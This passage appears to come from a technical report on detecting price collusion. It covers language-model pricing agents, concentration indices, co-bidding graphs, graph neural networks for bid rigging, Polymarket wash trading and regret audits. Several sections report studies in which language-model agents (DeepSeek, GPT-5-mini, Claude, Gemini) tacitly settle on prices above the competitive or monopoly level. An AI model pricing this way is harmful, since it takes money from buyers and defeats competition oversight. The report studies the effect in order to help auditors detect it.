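The table shows which prices sellers could sustain, but learning agents may not find them. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the collusion index fell as sellers were added but stayed above half with four. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) uses a different learning method and reports an average index of about 30% with two agents and 25% with three, though some sessions scored much higher. The HHI falls by a third when the number of sellers rises from two to three, so the HHI predicts these outcomes only loosely.

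### More sellers in language-model markets

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the number of sellers in a market run by language models. Each agent used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw past prices and their own sales, but not the demand formula. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods.

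Keppo and colleagues report that in markets with two agents, the agents settled on an average price of $1.80, 22% above the competitive level. Three agents settled on $2.00 (36% above) and four on $1.63 (11% above). Five agents did not settle, and their prices were 3% above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues conclude that adding sellers eventually breaks up collusion.

They measured all four against $1.47, however, which is the competitive price for two sellers. Their two-seller benchmarks match those of the logit market above. If the demand parameters stayed the same as sellers were added, the competitive price should fall, and the elevations look different:

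| Sellers | Average price | Reported elevation | Elevation over the competitive price for that many sellers | Share of the gap to the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% | 26% |

On this reading, three agents priced almost exactly at the monopoly level, and five still priced well above the competitive level. The five-seller figure may be too low, because the researchers recorded the lowest price in the final period for runs that did not settle.

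The definition of settling also becomes harder to meet as sellers are added. It requires all prices to stay within 5% of the lowest one for 100 periods in a row, and at least one price is more likely to leave that range when there are five sellers than when there are two. Two agents took 195 periods on average to settle, three took 208 and four took 542. The slowdown is probably real, but part of it may come from the definition. Two short-sighted agents settled at the competitive price in 159 periods, so failing to settle is not the same as competing.

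### Different sellers, different software

Counting sellers doesn't measure how similar they are. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that agents built on the same underlying model are more likely to converge on the same obvious price without communicating, and recommends using models from different providers. If that is right, HHI understates concentration in a market where every seller uses the same model.

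Keppo and colleagues tested several kinds of difference between two sellers, and repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, a closed model from OpenAI:

| Pair of agents | Price elevation, DeepSeek | Price elevation, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, with the same data | 22% | 57% |
| One patient, one concerned only with current profit | 10% | 36% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, the other does not | 7% | 42% |
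| Larger and smaller model | 21% | not tested |
| Language model and Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% | not tested |
| Language model and Q-learning agent that is still learning | 8% | not tested |

With DeepSeek, most differences between agents lowered prices. The exception was model size, where the larger model set a steady price and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it. Neither Q-learning pairing settled, so the 2% and 8% figures are again based on the lowest final price. A thousand periods is also very little time for a Q-learning agent to adapt to a new kind of rival.

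The GPT-5-mini results fit the word "fragile" less well. GPT-5-mini's mixed pairs charged less than its matched pair, but much more than any DeepSeek pair. The matched pair's average price of $2.31 was well above the monopoly price, and pricing that high reduces profit by driving customers away. If both agents charged that average, their collusion index would be about 0.14. In the pair with different patience, the average was $2.00 and the index about 0.96. Mixing the agents lowered prices but probably raised the sellers' profit.

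In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from different companies in a four-seller version of the logit market. The models were the cheapest versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Lee tested each model alone, all six pairings with two sellers per model, and one market with a seller for each model. Every combination had 20 runs of 200 periods, and Lee calculated the results from the last 50 periods.

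All eleven markets have an HHI of about 0.25 when each seller counts separately. Small price gaps barely affect this. In the Gemini and DeepSeek market, the DeepSeek sellers averaged six cents less, which would give each about 28% of sales and each Gemini seller 22%, for an HHI of 0.254. Counting every seller with the same model as one gives very different values:

| Models in the market | HHI by seller | HHI by model | Average collusion index | Range across combinations |
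|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.15 to 0.79 |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.11 to 0.92 |
| Four | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 | one combination |

The average index falls as the number of different models rises, but the choice of model matters much more. Markets with four Claude sellers averaged 0.79, while those with four DeepSeek sellers averaged 0.24. A mixed market of two Gemini and two Claude sellers had the highest index. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model ones (0.31 against 0.40, p = 0.38).

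Lee traces these differences to each model's starting price and when it stops adjusting. Every Gemini seller began at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which sellers of both models nearly stopped changing them. A market with two Gemini sellers therefore tended to settle at a higher price than a market made up only of the other sellers' model. After period 30, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. Because sellers so rarely punished undercutting, these high prices may not be collusion in Harrington's sense.

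Profits and market shares can be misleading evidence of collusion. Four GPT sellers had an index of −0.15, which looks like fierce competition, but their average price was 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. Their profit was low because customers had left. In mixed markets, Gemini raised the price but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when paired with them, because they charged slightly less and took more of the sales. In the ten-seller example, each of the three outsiders likewise earned more than each of the seven coordinating sellers, about 0.048 a period compared with 0.036. An investigator who looked for the seller that gained most could therefore pick one that never led a price rise.

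No effect of mixing two models was significant after Lee corrected for testing seven combinations. The evidence for the market with four models was stronger, though its corrected p-value was 0.049 on one test and 0.117 on another. Lee used one prompt and expects the ranking of models to change as companies release new ones. Other studies also find large differences between models. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), for example, two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents kept prices above the competitive level in more than 98% of rounds, while Llama 3.1 8B agents under one prompt priced below cost most of the time.

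Two identical models can behave differently if they receive different information. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied agents in a market where the cheaper seller serves everyone. Agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 periods lowered their prices to nearly the minimum available. In further tests, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices more than any other single change. A register of which model each seller uses would not show this difference in information, so an auditor would also need to know what data each agent receives.

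### Do agents built on the same model bid alike?

In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely agents that share a model resemble each other. They gave each of twenty language models from nineteen developers three different prompts, as if three firms had deployed it separately. Without communicating, the sixty agents bid on the same series of invented orders in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.

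As in the independence test on sealed bids, the researchers correlated the residuals of every pair of agents, here after accounting for the order's features. They did this for three auditors with different amounts of information. At a sampling temperature of 0.3 (a low setting for the randomness in a model's output), the average correlations were:

| What the auditor accounts for | Two agents on the same model | Agents on different models |
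|---|---|---|
| Two of the six order features | +0.110 | +0.023 |
| All six features | +0.059 | +0.000 |
| All six, with curves and interactions | +0.053 | +0.0001 |

The correlation shrank as the auditor's model improved, because part of the apparent link between agents was a shared response to public information. Under the strictest auditor, agents on different models were uncorrelated, but agents on the same model still had a small positive correlation on average (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078). This correlation varied widely by developer, from +0.17 for one developer's models to −0.05 for another's.

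Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, weakened the link. Under the strictest auditor, the same-model correlation fell from +0.070 at temperature 0 to −0.004 at 1.4. The decline was significant in a permutation test on all the pairs (p = 0.002), although 0.3 was the only one of the five temperatures at which the interval excluded zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a higher temperature. This would also make each agent's bids noisier, and the experiment does not show how it would affect prices in a real market.

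A correlation of 0.053 is very hard to detect in any single pair. Over 200 auctions, two unrelated bidders will typically show a correlation of about 0.07, positive or negative, by chance. An auditor would need about 2,800 auctions to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.053. Xu and colleagues could detect it because they averaged over sixty pairs.

On this evidence, treating all firms that use the same model as a single bidder would greatly exaggerate concentration. But the effect may be larger in other tasks. Xu and colleagues cite a forecasting study in which the errors of three independently developed models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.78. They suggest that forecasts have a correct answer that all good models approach, while bidding leaves more room for individual strategy. Pricing agents that start by forecasting demand might therefore make similar errors even when they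 use different models.

A test that uses only one seller's prices cannot detect dependence between sellers, however much data it has. An auditor has to compare sellers with each other, and so needs to know how much correlation is normal.

### Correlation among ordinary bidders

Xu and colleagues studied auctions on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records transactions in blocks. Specialist firms called builders assemble the blocks and bid to have theirs added. Intermediaries called relays publish the bids along with a lasting identity for each builder, so a researcher can follow the same bidders through thousands of auctions. The data cover 24 days, 5,408 auctions and 77,684 bids from 39 builders. Public information did not explain 44.5% of the variation between bidders.

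In theory, an auditor can detect even a weak link between two bidders by waiting for more auctions, provided that honest bidders are independent. Chance correlations shrink with the square root of the number of auctions, so after 20,000 auctions a correlation above about 0.026 would be suspicious, even allowing for the number of pairs in this market. But honest bidders on Ethereum do not appear to be independent, since among pairs with at least 1,000 auctions in common, one in twenty had a residual correlation above 0.909.

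To wrongly flag only 5% of honest pairs, a screen has to set its threshold at the correlation that 5% of honest pairs exceed. Many of the highest correlations came from one operator running several identities, which is legal and common. After the researchers removed the pairs they could identify as having the same operator, the threshold was +0.81. It fell to +0.50 when they also removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time, which might share equipment. These thresholds are 20 to 32 times what chance alone would require.

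More data does not help, because these correlations are not sampling noise. To check this, the researchers recalculated the correlations for the 55 pairs with at least 3,000 shared auctions, using smaller samples of those auctions. They also shuffled the auctions to see what chance alone would produce.

| Auctions used | Level that 5% of real pairs exceed | Level that 5% of shuffled pairs exceed |
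|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

With thirty times as much data, the chance level fell by four fifths, but the real level barely changed. Removing the five strongest patterns common to all bidders did not solve the problem either, since it lowered the real level only to 0.825 and raised the chance level to 0.233.

Calling the remaining pairs "honest" is an assumption. The researchers had no evidence of a common operator, but nobody has established that these pairs compete. If some of them collude, the true threshold for honest bidders would be lower. The +0.50 figure also depends on treating simultaneous bids as a sign of shared equipment, which Xu and colleagues say they did not verify. If some of the pairs that bid simultaneously are real competitors, +0.50 is too low.

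Even a threshold of +0.50 is more than nine times the correlation between two agents on the same language model, so in a market like this one, a pairwise screen would almost never detect that two bidders were using the same model.

### Counting operators instead of identities

A correlation screen would often flag the wrong pairs first. Five pairs of builder identities looked very suspicious because they had correlations as high as 0.992 and rarely displaced each other as the highest bidder. But each pair belonged to a single operator, so the two identities could not be colluding with each other. Xu and colleagues know of no behavioural statistic that distinguishes one operator using two identities from separate operators colluding. They propose that regulators instead count the independent decision-makers in a market.

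For one day of bids, they calculated an HHI from the share of the time that each bidder held the highest bid:

| Counting rule | Bidders | HHI | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity separately | 40 | 0.066 | 15.3 |
| Identities grouped by known operator | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| Known operators, plus groups that bid alike | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

The bids are identical in all three rows, but the index rises from 655 to 2,277 and then to 2,782 in the units of the merger guidelines. The first grouping puts it above the 2023 threshold of 1,800, and the second puts it above the 2010 threshold of 2,500.

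When bidders' operators are unknown, correlation can help identify which bidders share one. It separated pairs with a known common operator from all other pairs with an AUROC of 0.951. A cut-off of 0.80 found 23 of the 24 pairs with a common operator and flagged 5.4% of the rest. But those 24 pairs came from only six operators, so the 95% interval for the AUROC is wide, from 0.754 to 0.993.

Correlation was much less reliable without the labels. Grouping by behaviour alone raised the HHI by 42% to 143%, depending on the cut-off and the amount of data required. The increase also ranged from 63% to 189% when only the order of handling ties changed. At one cut-off, the method split up one operator's five identities and merged two separate operators who together held 17.5% of the top bids. A defendant could reasonably object to an HHI calculated this way.

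In other blockchain studies, the HHI also depends on what is counted. In *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, grouping addresses by owner raised the HHI for holdings of one digital token from 135 to 562, though the market remained unconcentrated under either set of guidelines. For Ethereum's builders, *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) counted blocks produced over fifteen months instead of highest bids and found an HHI of 3,186, with three builders holding 85.9% of the market. Because shares can also change quickly, *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) calculates the builders' HHI every week. In a retail market, several sellers could switch to the same pricing vendor just as quickly.

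Xu and colleagues' paper is a preprint, and its operator counts come from a single day. One of its two sources of labels can identify a builder only through a block it has won, so a builder that never wins may stay unlabelled. Together the sources labelled 24 of that day's 48 builders, but only 9 of the 39 in the 24-day data, where the sample included fewer winning blocks. The builders also don't use language models. Xu and colleagues link the two parts of their study by arguing that agents sharing a model could operate in a market as correlated as this one, but no one has yet measured both in the same market.

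## Graph analysis of bidders and traders

Six construction firms of equal size have a Herfindahl index of 0.17 whether they all bid against each other or split into two groups of three that never compete. A cartel would last longer in the divided market, where three firms could agree on prices without an outsider underbidding them. To detect such a division, an auditor needs to know which firms bid against each other, and a graph is a convenient way to record this.

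### Turning market records into a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. In public procurement, the nodes can be firms, with an edge between any two that have bid for the same contract. On a trading venue, the nodes can be accounts, with a directed edge from seller to buyer for each trade. Edges usually have a weight, such as the number of contracts both firms bid for or the volume traded.

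Raw counts of meetings make large firms look close to everyone. Wachs and Kertész (2019), in *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets*, therefore use Jaccard similarity, the number of contracts that both firms bid for divided by the number that at least one of them bid for:

$$w_{AB}=\frac{|c_A\cap c_B|}{|c_A\cup c_B|}$$

Here $c_A$ is the set of contracts for which firm A and at least one other firm submitted bids.

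Suppose firms A, B and C all bid for the same eight contracts, and A and B both bid for two more. The pairs C and D, D and E, E and F, and F and B each meet in two contracts. In the graph, thick lines join A, B and C in a triangle, and a chain of thin lines runs from C through D, E and F to B.

| Pair | Contracts both bid for | Contracts either bid for | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |
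| A and C | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
| B and C | 8 | 14 | 0.57 |
| C and D | 2 | 12 | 0.17 |
| B and F | 2 | 14 | 0.14 |
| D and E | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| E and F | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |

A tight group whose members meet often and seldom face outsiders is one sign of a possible cartel. Wachs and Kertész measure isolation by exclusivity, which compares the total weight of the edges inside a group, $s_{in}$, with the weight of those leaving it, $s_{out}$:

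$$\text{exclusivity}=\frac{s_{in}}{s_{in}+s_{out}}$$

For A, B and C, the inside edges add up to 2.07 and the outgoing ones to 0.31, so exclusivity is 0.87. For D, E and F it is 0.68.

Their other measure, coherence, is the geometric mean of the inside weights divided by their arithmetic mean. It equals 1 when every pair in the group has the same weight and falls when one pair meets much less than the others. The triangle scores 0.99. Wachs and Kertész say that coherence captures the intensity of contact as well as its consistency, but halving every weight would leave it unchanged, so three firms that rarely meet can also score 1.

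Neither measure uses the bids or the winners. If the auditor adds the winners, the data may show members of a group taking turns winning. Three evenly matched firms would win eight contracts in unbroken rotation by chance only about once in 1,100 series. Honest firms may still take turns, because a firm busy with last month's contract has a reason to bid high for the next one.

### Co-bidding networks in Ohio and Georgia

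Wachs and Kertész reason that cartel members who meet often find it easier to resist undercutting each other, and that outsiders make an agreement harder to keep. They therefore look first for places in the market where a cartel could survive, and then for suspicious bids.

Their algorithm grows a group from each firm in turn. At each step it adds the neighbour that most increases the group's fitness, and it stops when no neighbour would increase it:

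$$f_G=\frac{s_{in}}{(s_{in}+s_{out})^{1.5}\,|G|^{1.5}}$$

where $|G|$ is the number of firms in the group. Starting from A in the example, adding B gives a fitness of 0.089 and adding C raises it to 0.109. Adding D would reduce it to 0.063, so the search stops at A, B and C. The penalty for size reflects earlier findings that lasting cartels tend to be small.

Wachs and Kertész tried the method on school-milk contracts in Ohio in the 1980s. In 1993, representatives of two dairies confessed to rigging bids around Cincinnati with a third dairy. The algorithm identified the cartel firms as a group in every year from 1981 to 1990, and the group had high coherence and exclusivity. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the bidders among contracts 100 times for each year, keeping fixed the number of bids each firm made and each contract received. Groups with high scores on both measures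 were rare in both the real and shuffled data.

They then studied nearly 150,000 public contracts and 15,000 firms in the Republic of Georgia between 2011 and 2016. They called a group suspicious if its coherence and exclusivity both exceeded the 80th percentile for groups in a shuffled version of the same year's market. If the two measures were unrelated, this rule would still flag about 4% of the groups in a shuffled market.

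| | Suspicious groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, as a share of the reserve price | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| Coefficient of variation of winning prices | 0.098 | 0.117 |
| Coefficient of variation of the bids for a contract | 0.047 | 0.055 |
| Groups where one member formally protested another's win | 13.4% | 23.7% |

All four differences are statistically significant and in the direction expected under collusion. But Georgia's competition authority had confirmed no cartels in public procurement, so nobody knows how many of the suspicious groups were colluding. An exclusive group also faces few outside bidders by definition, and might charge more for that reason alone. If A, B and C own the only asphalt plants in a district, they will form the same triangle whether or not they have an agreement.

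In a simulation in the same paper, collusion was most common in coherent and exclusive groups. This adds less support than it seems to, because the simulated firms were programmed to collude only with rivals they had met in at least two thirds of their recent contracts, apart from a small random chance. Wachs and Kertész describe their measures as "more necessary than sufficient" for a cartel. Even that may be too strong, since firms that agree to stay out of each other's territory never bid for the same contract and so have no edges between them.

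### Graph neural networks for bid rigging

Co-bidding networks leave out the bids, while screens judge each tender without looking at related ones. A graph neural network can use both. It is a machine-learning model that classifies each node from its neighbours' data as well as its own. Imhof and colleagues make each tender a node and attach its screens, such as the coefficient of variation. They link tenders with similar lists of bidders, and give neighbour $j$ of tender $i$ the weight

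$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{r_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{r_{ik}}},\qquad r_{ij}=J_{ij}\,e^{-(t_i-t_j)^2/\lambda}$$

$J_{ij}$ is the Jaccard similarity of the two bidder lists and $t$ is the date of the tender. The model learns $\lambda$, which controls how quickly an older tender loses influence. Each tender also counts as its own neighbour, with $r_{ii}=1$. In effect, the network averages the neighbours' screens using these weights, transforms the result and repeats the process once.

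Suppose a rigged tender has a coefficient of variation of 8%, which looks competitive. It has two neighbours with coefficients of 3%, one closely related ($r=0.72$) and one loosely related ($r=0.10$). The weights are 0.46 for the tender itself and 0.35 and 0.19 for the neighbours, so the weighted average is 5.3%, which makes the tender look more suspicious than its own 8% does.

The same averaging can make an honest tender look rigged when a cartel ends and the same firms start to compete. Because $r$ always lies between 0 and 1, even the least similar neighbour gets at least 37% of the weight of the tender's own data. If a tender has 20 neighbours, its own screens therefore get at most 12% of the total weight.

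To test the model on unfamiliar markets, Imhof and colleagues trained it on all but one market and tested it on the one left out. Across eight Swiss and Okinawan markets, average accuracy was 91%, compared with 76% for a combination of machine-learning methods that used only the screens. When they added markets from Brazil, Finland and Sweden, the average fell to 84%. The abstract gives this as the result for twelve markets, but the detailed results list eleven.

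| Test data | Competitive tenders wrongly flagged | Collusive tenders caught |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Swiss and Okinawan markets, pooled | 106 of 1,168 (9%) | 1,599 of 1,744 (92%) |
| Finland | 98 of 310 (32%) | 132 of 161 (82%) |
| Sweden | 45 of 160 (28%) | 88 of 124 (71%) |
| Brazil | 15 of 68 (22%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Ohio school milk | 186 of 692 (27%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |

The 91% accuracy is probably optimistic for an agency studying a new market. Imhof and colleagues tried many combinations of training settings and reported the one with the highest average accuracy on the test markets themselves. Other combinations averaged between 79% and 90%, and an agency without labelled local cases could not tell which would work best.

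In one Swiss market, where the same few firms bid in nearly every tender, using the graph made the results worse. The graph model wrongly flagged 18 of the 38 competitive tenders, compared with 13 for the screen-only method, and its overall accuracy was 78%, compared with 87%. Imhof and colleagues suggest that data from the many rigged tenders had spread to the few competitive ones.

In Ohio, where most tenders had only three bids and rigging barely changed the bids, the model flagged competitive tenders slightly more often than collusive ones. Averaging screens over a graph does not create a signal when the screens on the nodes contain none. Wachs and Kertész had found the same cartel by looking only at who bid against whom.

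California's highway contracts tested the model on a market where no court had found a cartel and an earlier statistical study had rejected collusion. Imhof and colleagues report two results for the 1,245 tenders, one with every tender labelled competitive and one with every tender labelled collusive. The model flagged 78 tenders in one case and 11 in the other, classing 94% and 99% as competitive. A trained classifier does not use the labels of the tenders it judges, so the gap presumably comes from differences between training runs. Given the failure in Ohio, a low number of flags is only weak evidence that a market is competitive.

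### What the labels leave out

A model trained on past cases learns the patterns of cartels that were caught. Cartels that escaped detection may have behaved differently, and some of their tenders may be labelled "competitive" in the training data.

The Okinawan data show how uncertain labels can be. Of the four markets, Japan's competition authority established collusion only in the one for the largest contracts. For the other three, Imhof and colleagues rely on earlier research, in which a statistical classifier classified 90% of the tenders before the investigation as collusive. In the market for the smallest contracts, their own model flagged 36 tenders from the supposedly competitive period. They think some of these may be real collusion that continued after the investigation. If so, the model is better than its score suggests, but there is no independent evidence to confirm this.

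*Collusion Detection with Graph Neural Networks* (Gomes, Kueck and colleagues, 2024) uses a different graph, in which each node is a single bid. Edges join bids in the same tender and successive bids by the same company. Where the data allow, they also join bids for work in the same location or from companies based in the same place. The model learns separate weights for each type of edge. Gomes and colleagues compared the model with an ordinary neural network that had the same screens but no edges, using six datasets from Japan, Brazil, Italy, the United States and two Swiss regions.

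When the researchers trained and tested the models within a single market, the graph network had higher balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on collusive and competitive bids) than the ordinary network in all six markets. In Japan, its balanced accuracy was 0.91, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary network, and its precision was 59%, compared with 27%. These results may be too favourable because, although the researchers kept each company's bids together when dividing the data, bids from rivals in the same tender could be split between the training and test sets. Every bid carries the screens of its tender, so the same values could appear in both sets.

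The models performed much worse in other countries. The graph network trained on Japanese data caught 64% of the rigged bids in the Swiss canton of Ticino but almost none in Brazil. On the Ohio milk data its balanced accuracy was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Gomes and colleagues trained each model on a single market, while Imhof and colleagues combined at least seven, which is a likely reason their results differ. The two studies also classify different things, so their scores are not directly comparable.

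### Wash trading is a different kind of coordination

In wash trading, accounts that share an owner, or whose owners are working together, trade with each other to raise recorded volume without any real change in who holds what. American law prohibits it. In price collusion, separate sellers take more money from buyers, whereas a wash trader is in effect on both sides of the trade and gains by appearing active, for example through a higher ranking or a reward for heavy users. A wash trade can happen at the competitive price, so a price benchmark would not reveal it. A graph is better suited to detecting it because both accounts appear in the same transaction.

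The classic wash-trading pattern is a closed loop, in which an asset passes through several accounts and returns to the first. Researchers can trace these loops on cryptocurrency exchanges that record trades on a public blockchain. In *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, Victor and Weintraud (2021) search for strongly connected components, which are sets of traders in which a chain of sales leads from each member to every other. They count how often the same traders reappear, because loops can arise by coincidence. They then look for groups of trades that leave every participant's position almost unchanged.

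Trading loops are easy to break, sometimes by accident. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two accounts on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. The accounts passed 7,291 shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour, until an outsider's order happened to match one of theirs. In another market, 16 accounts passed 95 shares along a chain of 985 trades before selling them to outsiders.

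### How the Polymarket study scored accounts

The Columbia University study first appeared in November 2025. It had not yet been peer reviewed, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025). Its data cover 29 billion shares traded between November 2022 and October 2025. Polymarket did not check users' identities or charge trading fees, and many users expected it to reward active accounts with a new cryptocurrency. Each account is a blockchain address called a wallet, and one person can create thousands.

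Sirolly and colleagues start from the observation that wash traders usually close their positions, because they want their money back for the next trade. Each wallet $i$ receives an initial score $x_i^{(0)}$ between 0 and 1, the share of its trading volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. Honest traders close positions too, so the algorithm also considers whom they trade with. If $b_{ij}$ is the share of wallet $i$'s volume traded with wallet $j$, the final scores satisfy

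$$x_i=\tfrac12\Big(x_i^{(0)}+\sum_j b_{ij}\,x_j\Big)$$

Two wash-trading wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other start with a score of 1 and keep it. If they do 5% of their volume with outsiders who score 0.3, they still score 0.97. A market maker, which continually offers to buy and sell and earns the gap between the two prices, also starts at 1. But if its customers trade only with it and start at 0 because they hold what they buy, its score settles at 0.67 and theirs at 0.33.

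The algorithm flags a trade only if both wallets score above a cut-off. For each market, it chooses the cut-off between 0.8 and 0.99 that leaves the least trade between flagged and unflagged wallets. If, at every cut-off, more than 10% of the flagged wallets' volume comes from trades with unflagged wallets, the algorithm flags nothing in that market.

### How much it found, and how the researchers checked

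The algorithm flagged 24% of all shares traded on Polymarket. The weekly figure peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and returned to about 20% in early October. The algorithm flagged 45% of shares traded in sports markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. Detectors that looked only for simple patterns (quick exchanges between two wallets, triangles, chains and regular clusters) flagged just under 14% of all shares traded.

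These are percentages of the number of contracts traded, not of the money involved. Wash traders can produce large numbers cheaply by trading contracts that cost a fraction of a cent. In one market, on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, the algorithm flagged 98.5% of 326.5 million contracts, but all trading in that market was worth only $2.6 million.

Nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades on Polymarket, so the researchers could not calculate a false-positive rate or statistical power. Instead, they looked for supporting evidence that the algorithm had not used. Among wallets that had closed a position, 44% of those with scores of at least 0.9 typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of those with scores below 0.8. The price typically moved by less than a cent between opening and closing for 96% of the high-scoring wallets and 35% of the low-scoring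 ones.

Speed alone would be poor evidence of wash trading. On Intrade, an earlier prediction market, two of the largest traders closed more than half of their positions within the same second, but they did so to profit from price differences, not to wash trade.

Payments and names gave stronger signs of common ownership. The researchers found groups of wallets that traded almost entirely among themselves and either sent money directly to each other or had matching display names. For example, 200 wallets with names beginning "MAY" traded more than 116 million shares and together lost $57.86. The algorithm identified the large groups of this kind, some with tens of thousands of wallets. But the researchers chose some of its settings partly by checking whether it picked out odd-looking clusters in pictures of the trading graph, so its agreement with those pictures does not independently confirm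 its results.

The algorithm also missed some suspicious activity. At the preferred settings, it did not flag a wallet that sold about 12,000 shares to three others and bought them back 280 times, with a new trio each time. It also flagged nothing in the three largest markets, which were all about Donald Trump's or Kamala Harris's chances in the 2024 presidential election or Trump's inauguration. No cut-off separated a self-contained group in those markets. Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, had concluded that about a third of trading in the presidential market was probably wash trading. Sirolly and colleagues accept that the fall in mid-2025 may have happened either because Polymarket acted against wash traders or because the traders changed their methods.

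### Split identities and sellers who never meet

Splitting an identity helps a wash trader create volume and can help a bidding cartel hide. Suppose C in the six-firm example registers a second company and divides its bids equally between the two names. Each name now shares only four contracts with A and B. Depending on where it starts, the search finds either A and B alone, with an exclusivity of 0.36, or A, B and one of C's names, with 0.62. The original group scored 0.87, so the group no longer looks isolated, even though the firms and their bids have not changed. Company ownership records could allow an auditor to merge C's two names, but on a blockchain the auditor may have only payments and matching names.

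There may be no suitable graph for software that sets retail prices. Petrol stations and online shops post their prices publicly and sell to separate customers, so no transaction record links one seller to another. An auditor could draw an edge between sellers that use the same pricing vendor, but this would show only that the vendor had an opportunity to coordinate them. An edge could also join two sellers when one regularly changes its price soon after the other, but honest undercutting would also produce very strong edges.

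## Auditing a seller from its own pricing logs

Sellers keep records of their own sales even when no transactions link them to each other. An auditor can use these records to test one seller at a time, by checking whether it could have earned more by changing its prices while its rivals kept theirs the same. A competitive seller would have gained little, but a cartel member passes up profit in almost every round, because it could earn more by undercutting its rivals until they reacted.

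*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) turned this idea into a statistical audit. The auditor does not need the seller's code, its rivals' prices or the exact cost of a unit.

### What the seller logs

In the audit's model, a pricing agent draws its price at random from a list in each round. The probabilities can be very uneven, such as 90% for a price of 8 and 10% for a price of 6, and can change from round to round. The seller logs the probabilities, the price drawn, and the share of buyers who bought at that price.

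The probabilities allow the auditor to estimate sales at prices the seller did not charge. If $x_t$ is the share sold in round $t$ and $\pi_t(p)$ is the probability of charging $p$, the estimate for that round is

$$\hat x_t(p)=\begin{cases}x_t/\pi_t(p) & \text{if the seller charged } p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the log covers 1,000 rounds with one buyer in each. The seller charged 6 in 100 rounds and made 70 sales. Each of those sales counts as ten, because the seller had a one in ten chance of charging 6. That gives 700 sales in 1,000 rounds, so the auditor estimates that 70% of buyers would pay 6. The seller charged 8 in the other 900 rounds and made 360 sales, so the auditor estimates that 40% would pay 8.

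Here a simple average at each price would have given the same answer, but would be misleading if the seller experimented more on some days than others. Suppose half of all days are quiet and half are busy, and at a price of 6 the seller would sell to 60% of buyers on quiet days and 80% on busy ones. If it charges 6 with probability 10% on quiet days and 30% on busy days, the simple average is 75%. Reweighting gives the correct figure of 70%.

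### Calibrated regret

In learning theory, regret is the extra profit a seller could have earned, judged with hindsight. Calibrated regret measures how much more it would have earned by replacing each price it used with the best alternative to that price. For an assumed unit cost $c$ and $T$ rounds,

$$R(c)=\sum_p\max_q\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(p)\big[(q-c)\,x_t(q)-(p-c)\,x_t(p)\big]$$

For each price $p$, the auditor uses the estimated sales from the log to find the replacement $q$ that would have added the most profit. The sum of these gains is the seller's regret, which cannot be negative because keeping the original price is always an option.

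If a unit costs 2, the seller in the example earns $(8-2)\times0.4=2.4$ per round at a price of 8. At 6 it would earn $(6-2)\times0.7=2.8$. Its regret is therefore 0.4 in each round at 8, or 0.36 on average when the auditor includes the rounds in which the seller charged 6.

### The pass rule and the data it needs

The auditor sets a target regret $\bar r$ and a range of plausible costs, then uses the cost in that range that makes the seller's estimated regret smallest. The seller passes if

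$$\min_c\hat R(c)+\delta\le2\bar r$$

The error margin $\delta$ prevents a seller from passing just because its log contains too little information. It shrinks as the log gets longer and grows if the seller rarely tries some prices.

The number of rounds that Hartline and colleagues give as sufficient is

$$T=2\log\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\left(\frac{k\bar p}{\bar r}\right)^2\left(\frac1{\underline\pi}+1\right)^2$$

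With this much data, a seller whose true regret is at most $\bar r$ should pass with probability $1-\alpha$, and one whose regret is at least $2\bar r$ at every permitted cost should fail with the same probability. There is no guarantee for sellers between those levels.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example | Effect on the rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
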